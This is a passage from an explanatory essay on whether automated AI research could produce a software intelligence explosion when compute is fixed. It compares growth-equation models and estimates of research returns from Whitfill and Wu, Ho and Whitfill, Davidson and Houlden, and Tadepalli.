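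DeepSeek's researchers were responsible for only part of this elevenfold difference. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, five months of ordinary progress would account for a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. V3 was also a mixture-of-experts model that used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word, while Llama used all of its 405 billion. DeepSeek refined that design, but other researchers had introduced it years before, and Meta had chosen a simpler one.

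DeepSeek's handling of the slow connections is a clearer case of labour replacing hardware. The H800s would have spent much of their time waiting for data, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication code and arranged the training so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. Communication took up 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, which left fewer for calculation. DeepSeek also developed a form of attention that stores a compressed record of the earlier words in a passage. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model needed 93 percent less memory for this record than an older DeepSeek model, which made V2 much cheaper to run.

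These achievements show that skilled researchers can reduce the compute a model needs, but not how much compute the researchers needed for their experiments. DeepSeek stated that its figure of 2.8 million chip-hours excluded earlier research and experiments. If the company had 10,000 such chips for a year, it had 88 million chip-hours, and the final run took only 3 percent of them.

A company with few chips may therefore still be able to run many near-frontier experiments, if "near-frontier" means close to the size of its own largest run. The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that this isn't always so. They spent a larger share of their R&D compute budgets on final training runs than OpenAI did, so they had less left for other research relative to the size of those runs.

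People at Chinese AI companies don't talk as if labour had replaced compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that its newly released V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research on the next generation.

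### Why are Chinese models so close behind?

Chinese models nevertheless remain close to the frontier. Arena ranks models by having people compare answers from two of them and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61 percent of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months.

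A four-month lag would be remarkable if these companies had far less compute and no outside help. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold, so the frontier's effective compute roughly doubles every four months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need algorithms more than four times as efficient as the leader's to be only four months behind. The followers' algorithms are unlikely to be that much better. Either the compute gap is smaller than tenfold, the comparison understates their lag, or they get outside help.

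Published research is one form of help, because it lets a company skip ideas that others have already found don't work. In the earlier example, a company used 1,000 chip-days to test 100 ideas and found 10 that worked. A follower that reads which 10 worked can repeat only those tests, using 100 chip-days and no extra labour. American companies publish less than they used to, but a competitor can learn something just from seeing that a new kind of model works.

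Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, also passes on some of what the leader's compute produced. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. We can't infer from the number of exchanges how much their models improved. But an intelligence explosion would start from a company already at the frontier, which could use neither distillation nor copying.

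Chinese developers may also have more compute than they disclose. They can rent data centres abroad, and some chips reach China despite the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, roughly 25 times as many as it used for V3. Outsiders can't confirm the estimate. China also makes its own AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on them.

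Comparing research spending in China and the US might avoid some of these problems, because export controls make chips scarcer relative to researchers in China. Chinese companies should spend a larger share of their research budgets on compute than American ones if labour and compute are complements, and a smaller share if they are substitutes. Among Chinese companies, MiniMax spent 75 percent on compute and Z.ai spent 72 percent. OpenAI spent 59 percent by the narrower estimate of its research compute, which would suggest complements, and 87 percent by the broader one, which would suggest substitutes.

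Even without these confounders, the Chinese companies would be a better test of capability than of parallel labour, because DeepSeek had a much smaller research staff than OpenAI. If DeepSeek did make up for missing chips, it did so with well-chosen experiments and careful engineering, which means a higher q in the earlier formula. That is some reason to expect more capable AI researchers to save compute, but it is weak evidence about what a million more researchers of ordinary ability would add.

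## When does the growth model explode with compute fixed?

The CES formula gives the effect of a single increase in labour. For growth to explode, labour must keep increasing, and with a fixed stock of chips, the increases can come only from research itself. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find even better algorithms. But new ideas also get harder to find. A growth equation shows which effect is stronger.

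### The growth equation

Whitfill and Wu use the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency A rises, and θ (theta) is a constant. F is the CES formula, with experimental compute K and research labour L as its inputs. Its output represented the speed of research earlier, but here it represents research effort. The parallelisation penalty λ reduces how much a lot of simultaneous effort achieves.

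The exponent φ (phi) describes how the difficulty of improving A changes as A grows. If φ is 1, the same effort always raises A by the same percentage a year. If φ is 0.5, that percentage halves every time A quadruples, because the easier ideas are gone. If φ is above 1, each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces this kind of equation to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. In that model, ideas get harder to find, and technology grows exponentially only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, keeps growing. In AI research, better algorithms could play the same role as population growth, but much faster.

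Whitfill and Wu start from the moment when an AI system can do everything a human AI researcher can. Labour is then

L = H + A × K_inf/c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher when A is 1. If the company's chips can run 100,000 AI researchers at first, they can run 200,000 once A has doubled. Human researchers soon become a negligible part of L, which then grows in proportion to A while everything else stays fixed.

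### Three conditions

If A rises by one percent, A^φ rises by φ percent. AI labour also rises by one percent, which raises F by a smaller percentage, s, and F^λ by λs percent. Together, these raise dA/dt by φ + λs percent.

If this sum is above 1, the growth rate of A rises as A grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the sum stays above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time in the equation. If the sum is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

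Whitfill and Wu's three conditions follow from how s changes as labour becomes abundant. If σ is below 1, F approaches its ceiling, so extra labour adds less and less and s falls to 0. If σ is 1, s always equals labour's weight, 1 − γ. If σ is above 1, labour increasingly substitutes for compute and s rises to 1.

The table applies the conditions to one invented set of values, φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that s is already at its long-run value.

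| σ | Condition for an explosion | Sum in the example | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 73 years |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 3.7 years |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 7 months |

With these values, there is an explosion only if labour and compute are substitutes.

If labour and compute are complements, the condition for an explosion doesn't depend on AI labour. Once labour is abundant, fixed compute holds F constant, so progress can accelerate only through φ. F is also constant when a fixed number of people work with a fixed number of chips, so if φ were above 1, a research team from 2015 would eventually have produced an explosion without hiring anybody, buying chips or automating anything. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, though they don't rule it out. AI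 companies have needed fast-growing staffs and computing budgets to keep up their rate of progress.

The conditions describe the long run, and the first few doublings can look different. With γ at 0.5 and the two inputs in balance, s starts at 0.5 whatever σ is, so the sum starts at 0.85 in all three cases. Even if σ is 2, progress would slow down until labour had grown about sixfold, and only then begin to accelerate. A company that suddenly gained a hundred times as much AI labour would skip the initial slowdown. If σ were 0.71 instead, the same increase would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, but the sum would then be about 0.6 and falling, so progress would slow down after the jump.

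When φ is below 1, the condition for substitutes is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) > 1. The left side is the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, r is 1.4.

### When better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

The equation so far holds experimental compute fixed, however good the algorithms become. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has the same structure, with labour proportional to the level of software and compute for experiments held constant.

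A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's paper thought that this missed half of the feedback. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments on the same chips. The equation then becomes

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(A × K, A × K_inf/c)^λ

Doubling both inputs of the CES function doubles its output. If we ignore the human researchers, whose contribution soon becomes negligible, F therefore grows in proportion to A, and the condition for an explosion is φ + λ > 1 for every value of σ.

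The same example values now give 1.2 even if σ is zero, so the model also explodes when the inputs are complements. How easily one input can replace the other matters only if one grows faster than the other, and here they grow at the same rate.

The commenter wrote that φ would only have to be above 0. That is right if there is no parallelisation penalty (λ = 1). With λ at 0.7, φ has to be above 0.3, which is still a much weaker requirement than φ > 1.

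A low σ therefore limits how much a sudden surplus of AI labour can achieve at the start, but doesn't by itself stop the acceleration. The 5.7-fold ceiling at ρ = −0.4, for example, is proportional to the company's effective experimental compute, so after five doublings of efficiency it would be about 180 times the starting level.

### Experiments and researchers that improve at different rates

This amendment assumes that the same algorithmic progress helps both inputs, which another participant doubted. Most experiments consist of training models, while AIs doing research use inference compute, and methods that reduce the compute needed to run models may do little for training. But one participant argued that if algorithms improve at both small and large scales, experiments that test incremental changes should need proportionally less compute. The two kinds of compute may also become more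 alike if research shifts from testing model designs towards producing data, which mostly takes inference.

The discussion led to a version with two technologies. A_exp measures how efficiently chips run experiments, and A_cog measures how efficiently they run AI researchers:

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp × F(A_exp × K, A_cog × K_inf)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog × F(A_exp × K, A_cog × K_inf)^λ

If σ is below 1, the slower of the two technologies limits research effort. Efficiency in running AI researchers explodes only if φ_exp + λ and φ_cog + λ are both above 1. (It would also explode if φ_cog alone were above 1, but then it could explode even with only human researchers.) If σ is above 1, effort follows the faster technology, and one sum above 1 makes both explode.

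Suppose φ_cog is still 0.5, but φ_exp is only 0.2. The sums are then 1.2 for running researchers and 0.9 for running experiments. By the time the efficiency of running experiments has doubled 10 times, the efficiency of running researchers has doubled about 16 times, so the company has 64 times as many researchers per experiment as at the start. If σ is below 1, nearly all of the extra researchers are useless, and each doubling of experimental efficiency takes 1.07 times as long as the last. Growth therefore doesn't explode, although it would have if experimental efficiency had kept pace with researcher efficiency.

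If σ is exactly 1, whether the model explodes depends on the average of the two technologies' returns to research, weighted by γ and 1 − γ. In the example, the returns are 0.875 for experiments and 1.4 for researchers, which average 1.14, so the model explodes. The dispute over σ therefore matters again in the two-technology version, but only when one technology's returns exceed the threshold and the other's don't.

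The available measurements don't show a clear gap between the two. Tadepalli cites one estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the cost of running a model of fixed ability 3.2-fold a year, and another that the compute needed to train one halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction a year. Both estimates have uncertainty ranges from less than 2-fold to more than 6-fold. If both technologies received the same research effort and φ_cog is 0.5, these rates imply a φ_exp of about 0.4, and both sums would be above 1.

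However, the training estimate comes from years when companies kept enlarging their models. Tadepalli also cites an estimate that excludes gains that depend on scale, which puts the improvement in training efficiency at only about 9 percent a year. If progress with fixed chips is closer to that rate, the compute needed for each experiment would fall far too slowly to keep up with the growth in AI labour.

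### When experiments have to grow with the frontier

The amendment fails if only near-frontier experiments are informative and the company uses every efficiency gain to build a more capable model. A then cancels, as it did in the regression on near-frontier experiments. The number of tests stays constant while the number of AI researchers keeps doubling, so the original three conditions apply again, and if labour and compute are complements, growth explodes only if φ > 1. If the company instead stops advancing the frontier, the condition returns to φ + λ > 1 for as long as its test results remain useful.

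To cover the cases between these extremes, suppose the number of informative tests grows as A^a, where a is 0 if tests have to keep up fully with the frontier and 1 if they don't have to grow at all. If labour and compute are complements and labour is plentiful, growth explodes when φ + λa > 1. In the example, a has to be above 0.71, so the company must be able to run at least 64 percent more informative tests on the same chips each time efficiency doubles. It could do this by making tests smaller or choosing them better. In a taste-only explosion, the whole increase comes from AI researchers' judgement.

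### A model without σ

An online essay on AI research with constant compute objects to building the debate around σ. The CES function is static. It describes how the labour and compute available at one time combine to produce progress at that time, but an explosion depends on whether accumulated ideas make the same inputs more productive later. Even if extra labour could hardly speed up research this month, better algorithms might make next month's labour and chips more productive.

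The essay therefore gives ideas a separate effect on each input. In the notation used here, its equation amounts to

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (A^a × K)^(γλ) × (A^b × L)^((1 − γ)λ)

K and L are both constant. A one percent rise in A makes experimental compute a percent more productive and AI researchers b percent more productive. There is an explosion if

φ + γλa + (1 − γ)λb > 1

The example values give 1.2 when a and b are both 1, the same as in the amended model. When a is 0 and b is 1, they give 0.85, which is Whitfill and Wu's condition for σ = 1.

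The essay's author considers b the most important unknown. Nobody can measure it yet, and other sciences offer no precedent, because a discovery in chemistry doesn't normally make all chemists better at chemistry. In the example, b has to be above 0.43 if a is 1, and above 1.43 if a is 0. It could exceed 1, because better algorithms could make AI researchers both more numerous and more able. The author thinks a is high now. It should fall as algorithms approach the best that the chips allow, but it could stay high for a while if that limit is far off.

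The essay is right that σ alone can't settle whether there is an explosion. But its equation multiplies the two inputs together, which amounts to assuming σ is 1. If labour and compute are complements, the long-run condition depends on φ plus λ times the smaller of a and b. In that case, if a is 0, no value of b is large enough. The essay does allow for putting a CES function inside a growth equation, as Whitfill and Wu had already done. So the two approaches are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about a, the extent to which new ideas let researchers learn more from the same chips.

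### More researchers or better ones?

In all of these equations, A measures efficiency. After A doubles 17 times, the company's chips can run about 131,000 times as many AI researchers as before, but the equation doesn't make any of them more capable than the first. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. Forethought, by contrast, describes an intelligence explosion as a period of accelerating progress that ends in significantly superhuman AI.

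Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI systems become more intelligent without limit as effective training compute grows. If better algorithms make training more efficient too, the company could train a model with 131,000 times the effective compute on the same chips. Whether that model would be a superhuman researcher is a separate empirical question. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would give current kinds of AI systems every ability, because much recent progress has relied on tasks with answers that a computer can check; choosing a research direction isn't such a task.

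One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's paper found an efficiency explosion plausible but thought an intelligence explosion from software alone was less likely. The commenter who proposed the amendment saw an efficiency explosion as a step towards an intelligence explosion, because a company could let efficiency explode for a while, then set its enormous workforce to developing superintelligence or use its very efficient algorithms in a much larger training run.

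Ord regards the efficiency model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on intelligence whenever that would help more. This is reasonable if AI systems can already do all the research, as the model assumes. Tadepalli drops that assumption and defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks that still need people then limit the benefit of efficiency gains, while capability gains without efficiency gains only spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion, and the slower one limits the overall rate of progress.

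The choice of measure can also make progress look more explosive than it is. Ord gives the example of an AI system's average time between mistakes, which goes to infinity when its accuracy reaches 100 percent. The system is then perfectly reliable at one kind of task, but it isn't infinitely intelligent.

### How long can the acceleration last?

Tadepalli counts an acceleration as an explosion only if the growth rate keeps rising at a sustained rate however large A becomes. Strictly, this excludes anything that could really happen, because chips with a fixed speed can't become infinitely productive. Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field expects A to reach infinity. The equations are useful if they describe a large part of A's growth before something stops it.

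A might stop growing at the best possible algorithm for the chips, at the limits of neural networks as a method, or when AI systems run out of data on the skills they lack. It might also stop much earlier because of some weakness in the first AI researchers. But a ceiling needn't prevent most of the acceleration. Suppose the sum is 1.2, as in the example, and the ceiling lowers the growth rate in proportion to A, so that when A is at a tenth of its maximum, the rate is 10 percent lower than it would be without a ceiling. The growth rate would still rise until A reached a sixth of its maximum, which is fewer than three doublings from the maximum.

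Progress also comes in steps, which the smooth equation ignores. Ord calls the time from one improved AI system to the next the generation time. He proves that A can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time. If there is a minimum generation time, A stays finite at every date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

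This result matters more for the mathematical form of a burst than for its size. In the smooth version of the example, with a sum of 1.2 and a first doubling in one month, A passes 17 doublings after 7 months and reaches infinity after 7.7. If improvements arrive only once a month, starting with one that doubles A, A never reaches infinity but still passes 17 doublings in the tenth month. Each doubling still tends to arrive sooner than the one before, so this is a software intelligence explosion by the usual definition.

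A minimum generation time can end the acceleration if each generation improves A by the same proportion. Ord finds this plausible. In his account, people set the pace at first, and efficiency grows exponentially. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and then levels off near the ceiling. Only the accelerating period is an explosion in the sense of ever-shorter doublings, but most of the gain in efficiency could come in the faster exponential period that follows.

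A change in σ could also end an explosion. If labour can replace compute at first, but σ falls below 1 as labour becomes abundant and experiments don't come to need less compute, progress would accelerate for a while and then stall.

Measuring returns to research over a few years can't show how an explosion would end because, as Ord points out, two processes can have identical returns over any finite period and differ completely afterwards. A sum of 1.2 could produce the 17 doublings in Davidson's definition if the ceiling is 20 doublings away, but at most about a thousandfold increase if the ceiling is 10 doublings away.

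## Are the returns to AI research high enough?

If scarce compute doesn't limit research, whether growth explodes in the model depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Forethought's report on automating AI research, Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and efficiency doubles after two papers, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows.

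Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is an r of 1, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. If the work triples each time, r is 0.63, and if it grows by half, r is 1.7.

Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in less than a year.

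### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has to wait for automated research to estimate r, because human researchers face the same rising difficulty. In the growth equation, the pace of progress stays constant only if research effort grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. When that happens,

r = λ/(1 − φ) = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

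If efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

Ege Erdil and two colleagues applied this idea to several kinds of software in 2024. They estimated 0.83 for computer chess, a figure Tadepalli cites, and 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson also list 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the 2025 paper on compute bottlenecks, later found 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models.

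Eth and Davidson started from figures like these and adjusted them upwards. Improvements made after training, such as scaffolding, add to the gains from better training methods, and including them might raise r by up to a factor of two. AI systems also gain abilities that efficiency measures don't capture, and including those might raise r by another factor of two. Their best guess was that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if compute stays fixed.

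| Estimate | What it covers | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | none given | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, compute fixed | none given | 0.5–2 |
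| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, compute fixed | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Nearly every range includes 1. Only the chess estimate has a central value below 1, but chess programs are the least like today's AI systems.

The measure of research effort is a weak point in all of these estimates. For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing. This leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in the Transformer, which came from work on images. If research in those other fields grew more slowly, the true growth of effort was lower and r was higher. The data on progress are also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they had to assume it was constant.

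### Counting compute

Papers also don't show how much of the research effort came from chips, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate using OpenAI's inputs from the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Each year, the company's spending on compute doubled about 1.9 times and its staff about 1.2 times, while the efficiency of training language models doubled about 1.6 times.

To combine the two inputs, they assumed that the compute weight, γ, equals compute's share of research spending, which they put at about two thirds. With this weight, research effort doubled about 1.7 times a year, and r is 0.96.

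That figure applies to a company whose compute and staff both grow. If compute stops growing and σ is 1, each 1% that AI researchers add to labour raises research effort by only a third of 1%, because labour's weight, 1 − γ, is one third. (1 − γ) × r, or 0.32, is then the number to compare with 1. Multiplying by one third also reduces the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

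The result depends heavily on γ, and earlier guesses about γ varied widely. The table repeats the calculation for OpenAI's inputs with different weights.

| Compute weight (γ) | r with both inputs growing | Effective r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.29 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

With these growth rates, an explosion requires a compute weight below about 0.16. Even the commenter who thought Anthropic would gain far more from researchers than from chips made guesses that imply a weight of 0.29.

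However, the estimates don't need to be cut if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers. The estimate for language models then stays at 1.89, while the estimate from OpenAI's inputs is 0.96, which is still slightly too low.

In the intermediate cases, the outcome depends on a, the percentage by which the number of informative experiments rises when efficiency rises by one percent. With an r of 1.89 and a compute weight of two thirds, an explosion requires a to be above about 0.3 if σ is 1. If labour and compute are complements and labour is already plentiful, a has to be above about 0.53. An r well above 1 therefore reduces the value of a needed for an explosion, but it doesn't settle the dispute over compute.

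### Did growing compute inflate the estimates?

Chan and colleagues point out another problem with estimating r from the past decade. Compute grew enormously while researchers were improving their methods, so some of the measured software progress may have come from the extra chips. More chips allowed more experiments, and some methods, such as the Transformer, save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Both effects would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

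The bias could be large enough to matter. Forethought corrects for part of it by comparing two estimates of how fast image recognition became more efficient. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. If the same correction applies to language models, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for them falls from 1.89 to about 1.1, before any cut for the compute weight.

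There are biases in the other direction too. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. They also treat a very able researcher as equal to a certain number of ordinary ones, which may understate what more capable AI systems would contribute. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates measure how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips depends on how efficiently models run. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

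Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would speed up if Ho and Whitfill's estimates were right and nothing else held research back. With an average r of about 1.4, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. But this result uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers working at once would more than double the pace. With a λ of 0.7 and the same r, the tenfold increase would take about 32 months, so estimates of r can indicate whether progress accelerates but not how quickly.

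### How Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made the most detailed attempt to adjust r for fixed compute in Forethought's paper on the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion. They started with the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and changed it step by step.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
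| Improvements after training add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The first adjustment converts capability into an equivalent number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that using a doubling of training efficiency to train a better model is worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. They based this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without the two upward adjustments, the same calculation would give about 0.4.

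The reduction in r from 4 to 3 accounts for scarce compute, and it looks small. In their model, labour and compute have equal weight and σ is 1. If experimental compute had historically grown as fast as the number of researchers, half of the measured returns would have come from compute, and they should have cut r from 4 to 2. The later steps would then bring it to about 0.8. They chose a smaller cut partly because they thought the number of near-frontier experiments had not increased, in which case the historical figures already reflect a fixed supply of the experiments that matter. They may be right, but whether their median is above or below 1 then depends on the disputed question of which experiments count.

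Their r of 1.2 already includes labour's weight of one half, so it is comparable to Ho and Whitfill's reduced figures of 0.32 and 0.63, not to the unreduced 0.96 and 1.89.

### How fast and how far would it go?

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what happens after AI systems take over all of a company's AI research, with each human researcher replaced by 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. Four inputs determine the result:

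- **The initial jump.** Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research.** r starts between 0.4 and 3.6 and falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits.
- **The room for improvement.** Software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress, with a median of 11.
- **The gain from parallel labour.** Doubling the researchers doubles the pace of progress 0.15 to 0.6 times, with a median of 0.3.

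They ran many simulations with random combinations of these inputs. In about 60 percent of the simulations, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 20 percent it made at least ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of total progress means six years of software progress.

The initial jump affects these results more than the feedback loop does. The next table shows the results of Davidson and Houlden's equations when r varies and the other three inputs stay at their medians. "Software" here includes capability gains, and they assume it has recently been doubling four times a year.

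| r at the start | Fastest pace, relative to recent progress | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8× | 11 |
| 1.2 | 9× | 26 |
| 2.4 | 63× | 43 |

At their median r of 1.2, progress is eight times as fast from the first day but never gets much faster. After about seven doublings, r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow. The first year still brings more than six years' worth of software progress. Even with an r of 0.6, where progress slows from the start, the first year brings nearly three years' worth. The feedback loop produces a dramatic acceleration only when r starts well above 1.

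Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate of the room for improvement is mostly guesswork. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. They allow a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion for improving on the brain, because it learns from little data and works within biological limits.

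The simulations' most important assumption for the dispute over compute is that σ equals 1, which keeps labour's weight at one half however many AI researchers there are. If σ were 0.71, increasing labour 900-fold would reduce its weight to about 0.06. Unless experiments also came to need less compute, the effective r would then fall from 1.2 to about 0.15. The simulations show how an explosion might unfold if compute isn't a severe bottleneck, but they assume that condition and so can't be evidence for it.

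### The experiments Ho and Whitfill propose

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further statistical work on the existing data, which they expect would add little. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. This would measure the compute weight directly, without assuming that companies divide their budgets well. If σ is 1 and the weight is two thirds, halving a group's compute should slow its progress by about 37 percent. If the weight is 0.16, the highest that allows an explosion in the calculation from OpenAI's inputs, the same cut should slow progress by only about 11 percent.

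The groups would have to be large, because researchers differ greatly in ability and luck. A test with modest budgets also couldn't show what happens when labour grows a thousandfold, but it would still measure something that is now guessed.

They also suggest testing whether methods found in small training runs keep working in larger ones. If the methods usually do, a company with fixed compute could rely on small experiments. Third, they propose retraining models with different combinations of old and new data and algorithms, to find out how much progress comes from better data. If most progress comes from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely.

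They acknowledge that only a few organisations have enough compute to test methods at the scale of the largest models. One commenter on their proposal doubted that such experiments would reveal much beyond what ordinary machine-learning research already covers. The commenter would rather study the obstacles to automating research, such as how poorly AI systems learn from limited data or continue to learn on the job.

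Ho and Whitfill also raise a problem that none of these experiments would solve. Most models of an explosion increase the number of AI researchers, but an unlimited supply of copies of GPT-2 would hardly have affected the world. If we measured research output by how intelligent AI systems become, it would probably have grown much more slowly than efficiency, and r would be lower. But more intelligent researchers might speed up research far more than additional ones would.

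### Two conditions instead of one

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli deals with this problem by separating efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is only the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An AI system that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better and doing it with less compute as interchangeable.

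The company has a fixed number of people and amount of inference compute. Research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, so neglecting any of them limits overall research progress.

Efficiency gains alone can raise research output only so far, because only people can do some of the tasks. If AI can do half of the tasks, even infinitely efficient AI raises research output to at most 5.9 times what the people could produce without it. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. To keep accelerating, the company has to keep raising this limit by automating more tasks.

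Capability gains alone also fail, in their case because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Suppose the company has 1,000 people and enough inference compute for AI labour equal to 3,000 more. Even if AI learns to do nearly every task, total output can't exceed that of 4,000 people.

For an explosion, the returns to both kinds of progress must therefore be above 1, and high returns to one can't make up for low returns to the other. This is the main difference from Davidson and Houlden, who convert capability gains into additional researchers, so fast progress in capability can compensate for slow progress in efficiency. When they considered only the efficiency of running AI, they estimated an r of 1 to 2.

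### How Tadepalli measures the two returns

For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given result has fallen. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the 3.2-fold yearly improvement in running models, which is estimated from the prices of open models after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency. The combined estimate is that efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year. Staff at leading AI companies has doubled about 1.24 times a year, and dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

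Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a public list of all AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates its growth from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half of the time. The calculation has several steps:

1. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software, which leaves 1.3 doublings a year.
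2. Each doubling of the horizon brings about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work within AI's reach. The human-only share therefore halves about 1.7 times a year, or 1.35 times for each doubling of research staff.
3. Each halving of that share raises the limit on research output 5.9-fold, which is about 2.6 doublings.

Multiplying 1.35 by about 2.6 gives capability returns of 3.45.

The 60 percent in the second step is the weakest part. Tadepalli got it by fitting a curve to just 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, but research projects can take months, so the estimate extends the curve far beyond the data. If the fit includes all tasks above one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring,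 unlike much research.

### What the 49 percent means

Tadepalli gave each of the six inputs a range and drew 200,000 random combinations.

| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

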